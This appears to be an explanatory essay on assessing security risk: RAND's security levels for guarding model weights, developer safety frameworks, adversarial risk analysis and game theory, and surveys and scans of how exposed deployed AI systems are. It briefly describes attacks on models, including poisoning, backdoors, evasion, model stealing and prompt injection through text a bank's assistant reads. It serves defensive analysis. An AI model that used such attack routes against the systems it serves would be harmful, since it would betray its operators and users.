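Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL3, for instance, can probably stop an OC3 operation. The wording is weaker for SL5, the top level, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres.

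The levels are cumulative. SL1 consists mostly of ordinary commercial tools and good password practice. At SL2, the developer keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already be inside, so even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the store. This is an effective way to make theft harder because the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte.

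RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and interviewed 32 experts to decide which measures belong at which level. The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A measure against a particular method generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. These scores are opinions, as in simpler 1-to-5 likelihood scales, but they refer to a stated class of attacker and a stated victim (an average technology company with SL1 security), so other experts can challenge them more easily.

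The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND also warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat, partly because victims can take years to discover a state's operations and most never become public. Cost estimates can also be misleading, because a previously unknown browser flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for far less.

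A rating applies only to the asset the assessors considered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept RAND's attacker classes but applied them to the theft of research ideas. Weights are large files that a developer can lock away, but anyone who knows an idea can reveal it in conversation. The paper's experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exploiting exposed passwords and careless former employees. A company might therefore reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Neither rating would cover evasion or prompt injection, so RAND's levels don't help the bank with either of its main worries.

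Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the levels as setting out what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect an asset from a given class of attacker. This avoids guessing who will attack, but the number of attempts still matters. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a system had a 95% chance of stopping each operation and ten were aimed at it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%, assuming independent attempts.

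### The attackers that developers promise to stop

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Many of these frameworks define security requirements by class of attacker. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required models at its third safety level, ASL-3, to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights. An earlier version listed these attackers, including hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It also covered state-sponsored programmes, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques.

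The attackers a standard excludes matter as much as those it lists. Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND's OC3 includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. A company could therefore meet the revised ASL-3 standard without reaching SL3, even though both appear to cover criminals and employees.

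Putting all attackers on one scale can hide gaps in a system's defenses. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, but the measures needed only partly overlap. A company that has defended itself well against gangs may have done little about its own researchers, and the claim that it "withstands OC3" would then be true only of the gangs.

Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy in February 2026 with a third version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One reason was RAND's conclusion that robust protection against the strongest state attackers was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts the notes on the old levels in an appendix and covers industry recommendations,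 a roadmap and regular risk reports in the main text.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer expects. Signing is voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes signing as one way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act and says signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

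A promise to withstand a named class of attacker is easier to check than a promise of "appropriate security", but a company may still fail to keep it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

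### Ratings age when attackers improve

The main difficulty with all these ratings is that they can become wrong even when the system hasn't changed. Evtimov and colleagues made a related complaint that robustness benchmarks set the attacker's abilities in advance and keep them fixed. RAND describes its scores as estimates of current feasibility that may change substantially.

AI tools are a likely cause of such a change. In *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe how attackers can use advanced AI to study a target, deceive its staff, adapt known exploits and coordinate the stages of an attack. They expect that attacks will become cheaper, more people will be able to carry them out, and defenders will have less time to respond. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues solved most of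 a set of challenges that human competitors had solved, which is one sign of how far software can already replace human skill.

That result doesn't translate into months or levels of expertise, so its effect on a Common Criteria rating depends on the assumptions used. The table rescores the attack on the bank's app under a range of assumptions, with the bank changing nothing in any row.

| Change in what the attack requires | Points | Strongest attacker the app withstands |
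|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Moderate |
| Two weeks instead of two months | 15 | Enhanced-Basic |
| A proficient person instead of an expert | 17 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Both | 12 | Basic |
| Both, and anyone can download the attack software | 8 | None |

Saving time has the larger effect because time carries so many points in the official table. Cutting an attack from six months to one month removes 13 points, which is more than the whole range from Enhanced-Basic to the bottom of High. According to the Common Criteria manual, free tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks that used to need an expert, which is the case in the last row.

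Faster attacks can also undo protections that seemed absolute. In the manual's example, a key that changes every week defeats an attack that takes two weeks. If a tool cuts the attack to five days, the special value "none" no longer applies, and the attack may need very few points.

RAND's levels become outdated less obviously. An OC3 operation is one "comparable to" the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. If one person with AI tools can do as much as those ten could in 2024, that person's operation now belongs in OC3. An SL3 system may still withstand OC3 operations as originally defined, but far more people can mount them. Ten professionals with the same tools would also be stronger, and it is unclear from the definition whether they would still count as OC3. A developer's promise to withstand "criminal groups" is harder to keep than a promise to withstand a fixed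 amount of effort, because it covers whatever tools the groups acquire.

Certifiers already partly account for ratings going out of date. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the final report. The repeat search can find newly published vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show whether an old one now takes less skill to exploit. To find that out, someone has to keep the points for each factor and rescore them. A certificate that records only "Moderate" doesn't show whether the rating depended on scarce expertise, which a tool might supply, or on secret information, which it might not.

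### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders reply that they can use the same tools. A developer can search a product for weaknesses before release, when outsiders can't access it, starting with the residual vulnerabilities that evaluators have already found. Thapa and colleagues also consider new defensive abilities, and recommend automatic detection that works as fast as the attacks. GlobalPlatform notes that connected devices, unlike many smartcards, often receive regular patches, so a weakness need not last the life of the product.

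A defender can also raise the points that don't depend on the attacker's skill. Suppose the bank moves its detector back to its own servers, and an attacker now has to learn from live payments over a few weeks. This counts as moderate access, which is worth 4 points instead of 0. Even with the shorter time and lower expertise, the total rises from 12 to 16, and the system again withstands an Enhanced-Basic attacker, provided that no easier attack works. This gain could be lost, because an attacker who learns faster needs less access.

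The reply is stronger for ordinary software than for trained models. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often correct it and test the correction. Evtimov and colleagues found that even basic practices, such as patching and rejecting invalid inputs, are difficult to apply to models. Retraining on examples of a new attack often stops that attack, but attackers then look for inputs that the new training didn't cover. In the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined, many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, where tools that find and repair faulty code should help more.

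Timing also favours the attacker when a breach can't be undone. A bank can repair its fraud detector after a fraudster gets past it, which limits the losses to the payments already made. But a developer whose model weights are stolen can close the route the thief used but can't take back the copy.

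## Treating attack and defence as responses to each other

Attackers usually look at a system before they decide whether and how to attack it. If the bank strengthens its online checkout, fraudsters may move to shop terminals, and if both become hard to cheat, they may leave the bank alone. The probability of attack depends partly on the defences, so an assessor can't estimate it first and then multiply it by the other factors. This is the most serious objection to separating the system from the attacker. Terrorism analysts worked through it in detail in the years after 11 September 2001.

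### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, looked for a way to divide US security funding among cities. They defined the risk from one kind of attack on one target as follows:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This is the basic formula under other names. Threat is the probability of attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm. Willis and colleagues saw two advantages in it. Analysts can compare very different targets, such as an airport and an electrical substation, in the same unit. Each factor also corresponds to a way of reducing risk. Pursuing attackers lowers the threat, hardening a target lowers its vulnerability, and preparing for emergencies limits the consequences.

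They recognised that attackers adapt to anything that affects an attack's chance of success. But they left it to later research to work out how much a given investment would reduce the risk, which is the question where adaptation matters most.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the product ignores correlations among its factors and can't show how best to divide a budget. The correlations can even reverse a ranking. Suppose weekly retraining leaves the bank's fraud detector weak in half of all weeks, when 90% of campaigns would succeed, and strong in the other half, when 10% would. Fraudsters test it with small payments, and launch a campaign in 90% of the weak weeks and 10% of the strong ones. Averaged over all weeks, the chance of a campaign is 50% and the chance that one would succeed is also 50%, so the product is 0.25 successful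 campaigns a week. The true figure is much higher:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

Suppose the investigators' assistant has a steady 60% chance of attack each week and a steady 50% chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying the two gives the correct weekly chance of a successful attack, 0.30. If a successful attack costs the bank the same on either system, multiplying the averages ranks the assistant above the detector, although the detector is the greater risk.

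The formula would give the right answer if the assessor used the success rate from only the weeks in which fraudsters attacked. That rate is 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. But the 82% reflects the fraudsters' timing as well as the detector's weakness, so no test of the detector alone would produce it. Methods such as FRAME, which multiply separately estimated factors, can make the same error.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as the factors of risk but rejected multiplying them for terrorism. Unlike storms, terrorists prefer vulnerable targets, so the factors aren't independent. The Council recommended that the department write risk as f(T, V, C), a function that analysts still had to work out. It also described how fixed attack probabilities cause errors. An analysis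 that ignores attackers' ability to switch targets tends to overstate the benefit of a defence, and one that ignores deterrence tends to understate it.

### An attacker who does research first

An attacker can make the defender's analysis misleading even without knowing anything about it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. Without any defence, a successful attack kills one million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, reducing deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success.

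On these facts the attacker chooses B, and the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance. The expected number of lives saved is then:

defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

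defending partly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan. The table shows the attack probabilities and the resulting expected deaths for three levels of research.

| What the attacker can find out | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected deaths if only B is defended | Expected deaths if both are partly defended |
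|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker uses A whenever it will work and B when only B will, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other 28% of the time, neither plan will work and there is no attack. (A later sentence in the paper gives the possible probabilities of A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but the last figure should be 0.)

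Research changes these probabilities only if it could change the attacker's choice. Suppose it could move the attacker's estimate for B no further than 80% or 40%, and for A no further than 35% or 25%. B would look better whatever the attacker learned, so the first row would still apply.

Brown and Cox also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because that is the only case in which there might be no attack. This doesn't follow from their figures. The probability of an attack falls to 72%, but the research prevents only attacks that would have failed, so every remaining attack succeeds. With no defences, the expected deaths are 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can find out nothing.

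### Estimates that attackers react to

Attackers may also learn the results of the defender's analysis, or infer them from where the defender spends money. Brown and Cox describe experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the third. Any such ranking is self-defeating, because the attacker does not choose the attacks ranked most likely.

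An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has no idea which attack would work might follow the defender's assessment and try the attack rated most likely to succeed. That attack then happens even if the defender ranked the attacks at random, so a good match between forecasts and attacks would not show that the experts knew anything.

The measured "probability of success given an attack" also depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose the chance of defrauding the bank varies from week to week, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, and fraudsters can tell what it is. A group that attacks whenever the chance is at least 50% will wait two weeks on average and succeed 75% of the time. Against the same detector, a group that holds out for at least 90% will wait ten weeks on average and succeed 95% of the time.

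Another of Brown and Cox's invented examples shows that records of past attacks don't solve this problem. The defender knows the totals in the last row of this table, while the attackers also know which attacks their elite members carried out.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
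| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely to succeed as A for either group. A appears four times as likely to succeed in the totals only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who relied on the totals would defend against A. If the new defences made everyone switch to B and each group's success rate with B held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

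The example doesn't explain why elite attackers, who know that B works better, have nearly always chosen A. Perhaps A does more damage or costs less, in which case moving them to B could still help the defender. But the defender would need to know the reason, and the totals don't show it.

### The case for keeping attack probabilities

Barry Ezell and four colleagues had defended the product formula in 2010, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability, whether of an attack, an earthquake or an engine failure, depends on what the assessor knows, so analysts can take attackers' knowledge and decisions into account when estimating the probability of an attack. After Brown and Cox's article, Ezell and Andrew Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already did this. They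 also complained that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. They added that one counterexample, however small, is enough to disprove a general claim.

Brown and Cox's own example partly supports Ezell. If the defender knows that the attacker can research B, ordinary probabilities give the right answer. The defender must use 0.6 for the probability of attack B and 1 for its chance of success, since the attacker will use B only after confirming that it works. For A, the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. These figures give the correct total of 720,000 expected deaths without defences. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for example with a decision tree. They object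 to replacing that model with a single number based on what the defender knows today.

The two sides still disagree about what to do when a defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out. Ezell's approach would have experts estimate that too, but Brown and Cox doubt that the estimates would be useful. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which they say found expert judgements slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell points to a US military system for predicting crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. In reply, Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system, which found that simple models came close to the targets mainly by predicting that each country's situation would stay the same, and so missed the start and end of every conflict.

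A counterexample can show that the formula sometimes gives bad advice, but not how often, and neither side measured that. Most official definitions describe risk in terms of likelihood and impact, but *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (Oltramari and Kott, 2018) found that cybersecurity practitioners don't. They mainly used terms that reflect a contest with an adversary. This suggests that the official definitions don't fit how practitioners think about their work, but not that practitioners make better decisions than the formula would.

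### Predicting the attacker's best response

Cox recommends replacing the product with two-level optimisation. The defender works out what the attacker would do in response to each possible defence, and then chooses the defence with the best result:

1. For each defence d, find a*(d), the attack that is best for the attacker.
2. Choose the d that gives the smallest loss when the attacker responds with a*(d).

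Suppose a fraud group that targets the bank could take €2 million through the online checkout or €1.5 million through shop terminals, but not both. The bank has money for one improvement. If it spends it all on the checkout, the possible loss there falls to €500,000. If it splits the money between the two, the possible losses fall to €1.2 million at the checkout and €900,000 at the terminals.

If the team assumes that fraudsters will keep attacking the checkout, as they always have, it will spend everything there and expect a loss of €500,000. The fraudsters will move to the terminals and take €1.5 million. If the team spreads the money instead, the most the fraudsters can take is €1.2 million. Assuming that the target stays fixed overstates the value of the checkout defence by €1 million. The National Research Council attributed this error to ignoring attackers' ability to switch targets.

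This calculation assumes that the fraudsters see the defences first. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the title of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, refers to the same order of events. In other cases neither side sees the other's choice in advance, and game theory looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. Suppose the bank can't make either improvement but can have investigators watch one channel each day, where they would stop all fraud. If they always watched the checkout, fraudsters would always use the terminals. In equilibrium, the investigators choose at random and watch the checkout on 57% of days, which makes the two channels equally attractive to the fraudsters:

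€2 million × 0.43 = €1.5 million × 0.57

The fraudsters attack the checkout only 43% of the time, even though it is the richer target, because the bank watches it more. The calculation produces this attack probability, so the team doesn't have to ask experts for it. But the result is right only if the fraudsters also know the figures and reason the same way.

Game theorists call this assumption common knowledge. Each side knows the other's options and goals, knows that the other side knows its own, and so on. In a Bayesian game, a player can be unsure what type of opponent it faces, but the standard version still assumes that both sides start from the same probabilities for each type. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which deals with attacks by an organisation's own staff, calls this unrealistic. A bank and a criminal group have no reason to start from the same probabilities about each other.

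### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge. David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed it in 2009 as a compromise between game theory and ordinary risk analysis. It is used to advise only the defender, who models the attacker's decision but represents uncertainty about the attacker's goals and beliefs with probability distributions. The defender draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out the best attack for each. The share who choose a given attack is its estimated probability. The defender repeats this for every possible defence, so each defence has its own attack probabilities.

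The bank can work out its choice between the two improvements by hand. Suppose the fraudsters attack only if they would steal more than the campaign costs them. The team doesn't know that cost but thinks every value between €1 million and €2 million is equally likely.

| Where the bank spends the money | Fraudsters' best target | Loss if they attack | Probability of attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
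| Nowhere | Checkout | €2 million | 100% | €2 million |
| Checkout only | Terminals | €1.5 million | 50% | €750,000 |
| Both | Checkout | €1.2 million | 20% | €240,000 |

Spreading the money reduces the loss from an attack by 40%, but it reduces the expected loss by 88% because most fraudsters no longer find an attack worthwhile. A team that kept the attack probability at 100% would miss this deterrence and undervalue the improvement.

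*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses this order of events, in which the attacker observes the security controls before choosing. It also describes a longer sequence in which the defender can recover after a successful attack. Simultaneous choices are harder to model because, to predict the attacker, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) compares these nested models to "level-k" thinking, where k is the number of steps a person reasons ahead. The analyst has to stop at some level, usually when there is no information to support another.

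The calculations can also be slow because the computer has to solve the attacker's problem again for each simulated attacker and each defence. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), nobody had yet proposed a general-purpose algorithm for the models it studied, in which the attacker's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

### Preparing for a range of probabilities

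Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation when a defender has no good basis even for a probability distribution. The defender lists all the sets of attack probabilities that fit what is known and chooses the defence whose worst result across the list is least bad.

In the example, the list of attackers is the three rows of the table of attack probabilities. The worst result is 342,000 expected deaths if only plan B is defended and 144,000 if both plans are partly defended, so robust optimisation favours splitting the defence. Worst-case testing starts with the strongest attacker, whereas this method covers only the attackers on the list.

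Splitting the defence is the cautious choice, but if the attacker can find out nothing, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only against B. Suppose the defender rules out the last row and thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker can research B. The expected deaths are then 120,000 from defending only against B and 132,000 from splitting the defence. Defending only against B is better on average unless the chance of research exceeds 62.5%. A defender who trusts the 50% estimate should therefore defend only against B, while one who thinks the estimate is a guess has a good reason to split the defence.

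Willis and colleagues had already given similar advice in 2005. Their formula for terrorism risk multiplied three numbers, but they warned against basing funding on a single best estimate. They recommended combining several estimates so that the resulting decisions would not be badly wrong in any plausible future.

### Use in machine-learning security

Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues applied game theory to machine learning in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their starting point was that spam filters get worse after they go into service because spammers learn to defeat them. In their model, each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who chooses the changes with the smallest total penalty that will get it past the filter, as long as the gain outweighs that penalty. The designer predicts those changes and adjusts the filter accordingly. The adjusted filter rates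 an innocent-looking message as more likely to be spam if a spammer could easily have made it from an obvious spam message. In the researchers' experiments, this filter did much better than one trained in the usual way.

The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter and that the designer knows the spammer's costs. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) treats such shared knowledge as unrealistic in machine-learning security and uses adversarial risk analysis instead. It includes an attacker who sends misleading examples without knowing anything about the classifier, so each side has to guess what the other will do.

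Adversarial retraining can also be treated as a two-level problem. At the lower level, a program searches for the altered input that causes the largest error. At the upper level, training adjusts the model to reduce that error. The designer doesn't need to know the attacker's costs, because the method assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the model's owner wants to avoid. The method still needs a limit on how far the attacker can alter an input. Kireev and colleagues' defences for fraud detectors account for the attacker's economics by considering only alterations that would be profitable.

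These methods predict how an attacker would alter an input, but they usually assume that an attack will happen, so they help more with the success term in the basic formula than with the probability of attack. For example, retraining a fraud detector might lead fraudsters to target another bank, or the same bank's complaints process, and a model that includes only payments would not show either change.

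### Different recommendations from the same data

Two analysts who agree on all the scenarios and figures may still recommend different defences. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, argue that likelihoods and consequences don't determine a decision until someone interprets them. An analyst can treat likelihoods as probabilities, which add up to 1 across all scenarios, or as possibilities, which are scores for how plausible each scenario is. Possibilities don't have to add up to 1, and the analyst looks at the highest one instead of the total. Consequences can be amounts, such as energy lost, or categories, such as "working" and "failed".

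The combinations give four perspectives, which Eisenberg and Alderson call risk, reliability, adversary and safety. They illustrate the perspectives with an invented power grid that faces four kinds of blackout. The operator can choose one of four designs, each of which prevents one kind of blackout, and each perspective leads to a different choice.

| Blackout that the design prevents | Probability | Possibility | Energy lost (MWh) | Perspective that recommends the design |
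|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 15 | Risk: smallest expected loss |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | Adversary: smallest worst loss |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | Reliability: lowest probability of losing 20 MWh or more |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 25 | Safety: lowest possibility of losing 20 MWh or more |

The example proves that the perspectives can disagree, but its numbers are hypothetical, and some of the differences are small. The expected loss is 3.0 MWh with the first design and 3.05 MWh with each of the others, so an operator who cared only about expected loss would have little reason to prefer the first. The second design reduces the worst loss from 1,000 MWh to 25 MWh and raises the expected loss by only 0.05 MWh, so most operators would probably choose it.

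The adversary perspective also depends on which attacks the analyst considers possible. Ignoring any scenario with a possibility of 0.01 or less would exclude the 1,000 MWh blackout and change the recommendation to the fourth design. Attacker-defender models of infrastructure similarly depend on how many components an attacker can disable at once. Eisenberg and Alderson note that a slight change in this number can produce a completely different list of critical components. Someone still has to judge what attackers can do, even though the method uses no attack probabilities.

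### What the models need to know about the attacker

Modelling the attacker's response replaces one hard estimate, the probability of attack, with several others. The table lists what an assessor has to supply for each method.

| Method | Information about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Product formula | The probability of each attack |
| Two-level optimisation | The attacker's options, goals and costs, and what the attacker can see of the defences |
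| Game theory | The same, plus what each side believes about the other |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A probability distribution for each goal, cost and belief that the defender is unsure about |
| Robust optimisation | The full range of attack probabilities to prepare for |

Some of these inputs are easier to estimate than an attack probability. A bank can work out how much someone could take through its checkout, and perhaps what stolen cards cost. Beliefs are much harder to observe. All the methods except robust optimisation also rely on attackers choosing what is best for them, or on experts predicting their choice directly. Robust optimisation needs similar assumptions to set its range of probabilities. In 2010, the National Research Council found that specialists disagreed about whether game theory should replace traditional risk analysis, and that full game-theoretic methods weren't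 ready for problems of realistic complexity. As a simpler interim step, it suggested doing an ordinary analysis, asking how attackers would respond to the resulting defences, and repeating the analysis.

A defender doesn't always need every input. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. In the example of the two improvements, the bank can choose between them without knowing what a campaign costs the fraudsters. The fraudsters' best gain is €1.2 million if the bank spreads the money and €1.5 million if it protects only the checkout, so spreading the money is at least as good whatever their costs are.

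To decide how much the improvement is worth, the bank does need to know what a campaign costs the fraudsters. If it costs €1 million, they will still attack, and spreading the money saves the bank €800,000. If it costs €1.3 million, they will give up, and the bank saves the full €2 million. If it costs more than €2 million, they would never have attacked, and the improvement saves nothing.

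## How much access and potential harm deployed systems present

The bank can find out what its own systems let fraudsters do, even though it may never learn what a campaign costs them. Such evidence is also relevant to the dispute over whether to test against the strongest attacker or start from likely ones. Many research papers assume that an attacker can alter a tenth of the training data or query a model thousands of times. If few deployed systems allow that, tests based on these assumptions overstate the risk.

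### What practitioners reported in 2023

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked people who build AI systems how much access they gave outsiders. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, 271 practitioners answered all or part of the anonymous, 43-question survey. The researchers recruited them through social media, personal contacts and online communities. About half had models in production, and each participant answered for a single project.

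The main questions were whether third parties had open access, controlled access or no access to the training data and to the model's parameters, inputs and outputs. Participants also estimated what share of the training data came from public sources, such as the internet, and how many outputs an outsider could get by querying the model over its entire deployment.

Of the participants, 32.8% let outsiders query the model and see its outputs but not access the training data or parameters. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, 7.4% accepted queries without showing the results, and 1.8% gave outsiders access to everything.

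These percentages are shares of all 271 participants, but 68 of them skipped at least one of the four access questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, 44% let outsiders query the model and see its outputs, and 34% gave no access. If everyone who skipped a question allowed queries with visible outputs, the share of all participants who did so would rise from 32.8% to 58%.

Grosse and colleagues then checked how often the conditions for particular attacks held.

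| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model's parameters and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The model's inputs, without its parameters | 34.6% |
| Backdoor | The training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Model stealing | The model's inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The model's inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

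Few systems expose their parameters or training data (first and third rows), which people who start from likely attackers can cite in support of their approach. But more than a third of the participants met the conditions for black-box attacks. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they studied are relevant in practice, and suggest that limited access may help explain why so few attacks are on record.

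### How much data and how many queries

Outsiders had open access to the training data in 6.6% of cases and no access in 71.6%. By contrast, most papers on poisoning assume the attacker can alter a substantial part of the training data. In an earlier review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered 10% to 30% of the data.

To compare the assumptions in research papers with practice, Grosse and colleagues treated public data as data that an attacker could alter. About 30% of participants used no public data, and 20% used some but less than 10%. At most 10.7% fell in the range that most papers assume, and up to 30% used more. Another 20.7% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on the rarest case.

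The questionnaire may have produced part of this gap. Its printed answer options jump from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%", so a participant who took 20% of the data from public sources had no suitable answer. The comparison also overstates what attackers can do, because someone who can edit a few web pages doesn't control all the public data in a training set. The researchers didn't know what quality checks companies applied to that data.

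Training data that outsiders can't access may still contain material they wrote, like the customer complaints the bank uses for labels. About 42% of participants who said their training data was inaccessible had taken at least 1% of it from public sources.

Research and practice are similarly mismatched on query numbers. The table compares the limits that participants reported with the number of queries that published attacks needed.

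| Queries an outsider can make | Share of participants | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the evasion papers assume 100 to 1,000 queries, a range that applies to only 4.8% of participants. Grosse and colleagues therefore call the usual assumptions too generous to the attacker and recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

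However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works within any higher limit. In total, 24% of all participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is more than half of those who allowed any. Reducing the attack to 100 queries would raise the share only to 29%. Assuming 1,000 queries is therefore less unrealistic than the table first suggests, mainly because so many owners set no limit. Owners could easily add one, so researchers shouldn't rely on there being none.

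The sample was not random. Most participants lived in Europe or North America, and only 4.8% of them, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance, so the survey can't show what is normal for a bank. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes random sampling. Some answers also conflict. The paper gives both 48.1% and 36.5% as the share of models that outsiders couldn't query.

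### Why access doesn't prove vulnerability

The survey measured whether an attacker would have enough access to attempt an attack, but it did not test attacks on the participants' systems. Someone who can query a model still has to find an input that fools it, get past any other checks and gain something from the result. Black-box evasion was possible in principle on 34.6% of the systems, but it may succeed on far fewer.

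A lack of access doesn't prove safety either. Merchants can't query the bank's language-model assistant or see the summaries it writes for investigators, so it gives outsiders no access as the survey measures it. But the assistant reads what merchants write to explain disputed sales, which is all the access that prompt injection requires. The participants could report only the channels they knew about, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater.

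This gap matters more now than in 2023. The researchers excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT because they wanted participants who handled models or data directly. Since then, many organisations have deployed language models without training any themselves.

### Exposed language-model services

Newer studies have measured exposure by scanning the internet instead of asking owners. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 320,102 services built with 15 common tools, found by 20 April 2025. Some of these may not run a language model, since the 15 tools include Jupyter Notebook, a general programming environment.

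The researchers then sent requests to a sample of services for each of 13 tools, without logging in. Response rates varied widely by tool. Among services running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, 309 of 384 answered, compared with only two of 381 running Open WebUI, a chat interface. Applying each tool's rate to its total suggests that about 133,000 services, 94% of them running Ollama, would answer requests without a login, which is less than half the headline number.

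In the sample of open Ollama services, 57% responded to requests to generate text and 28% responded to requests to delete a model. Anyone who finds such a service can use the owner's computing power and may be able to disable the service.

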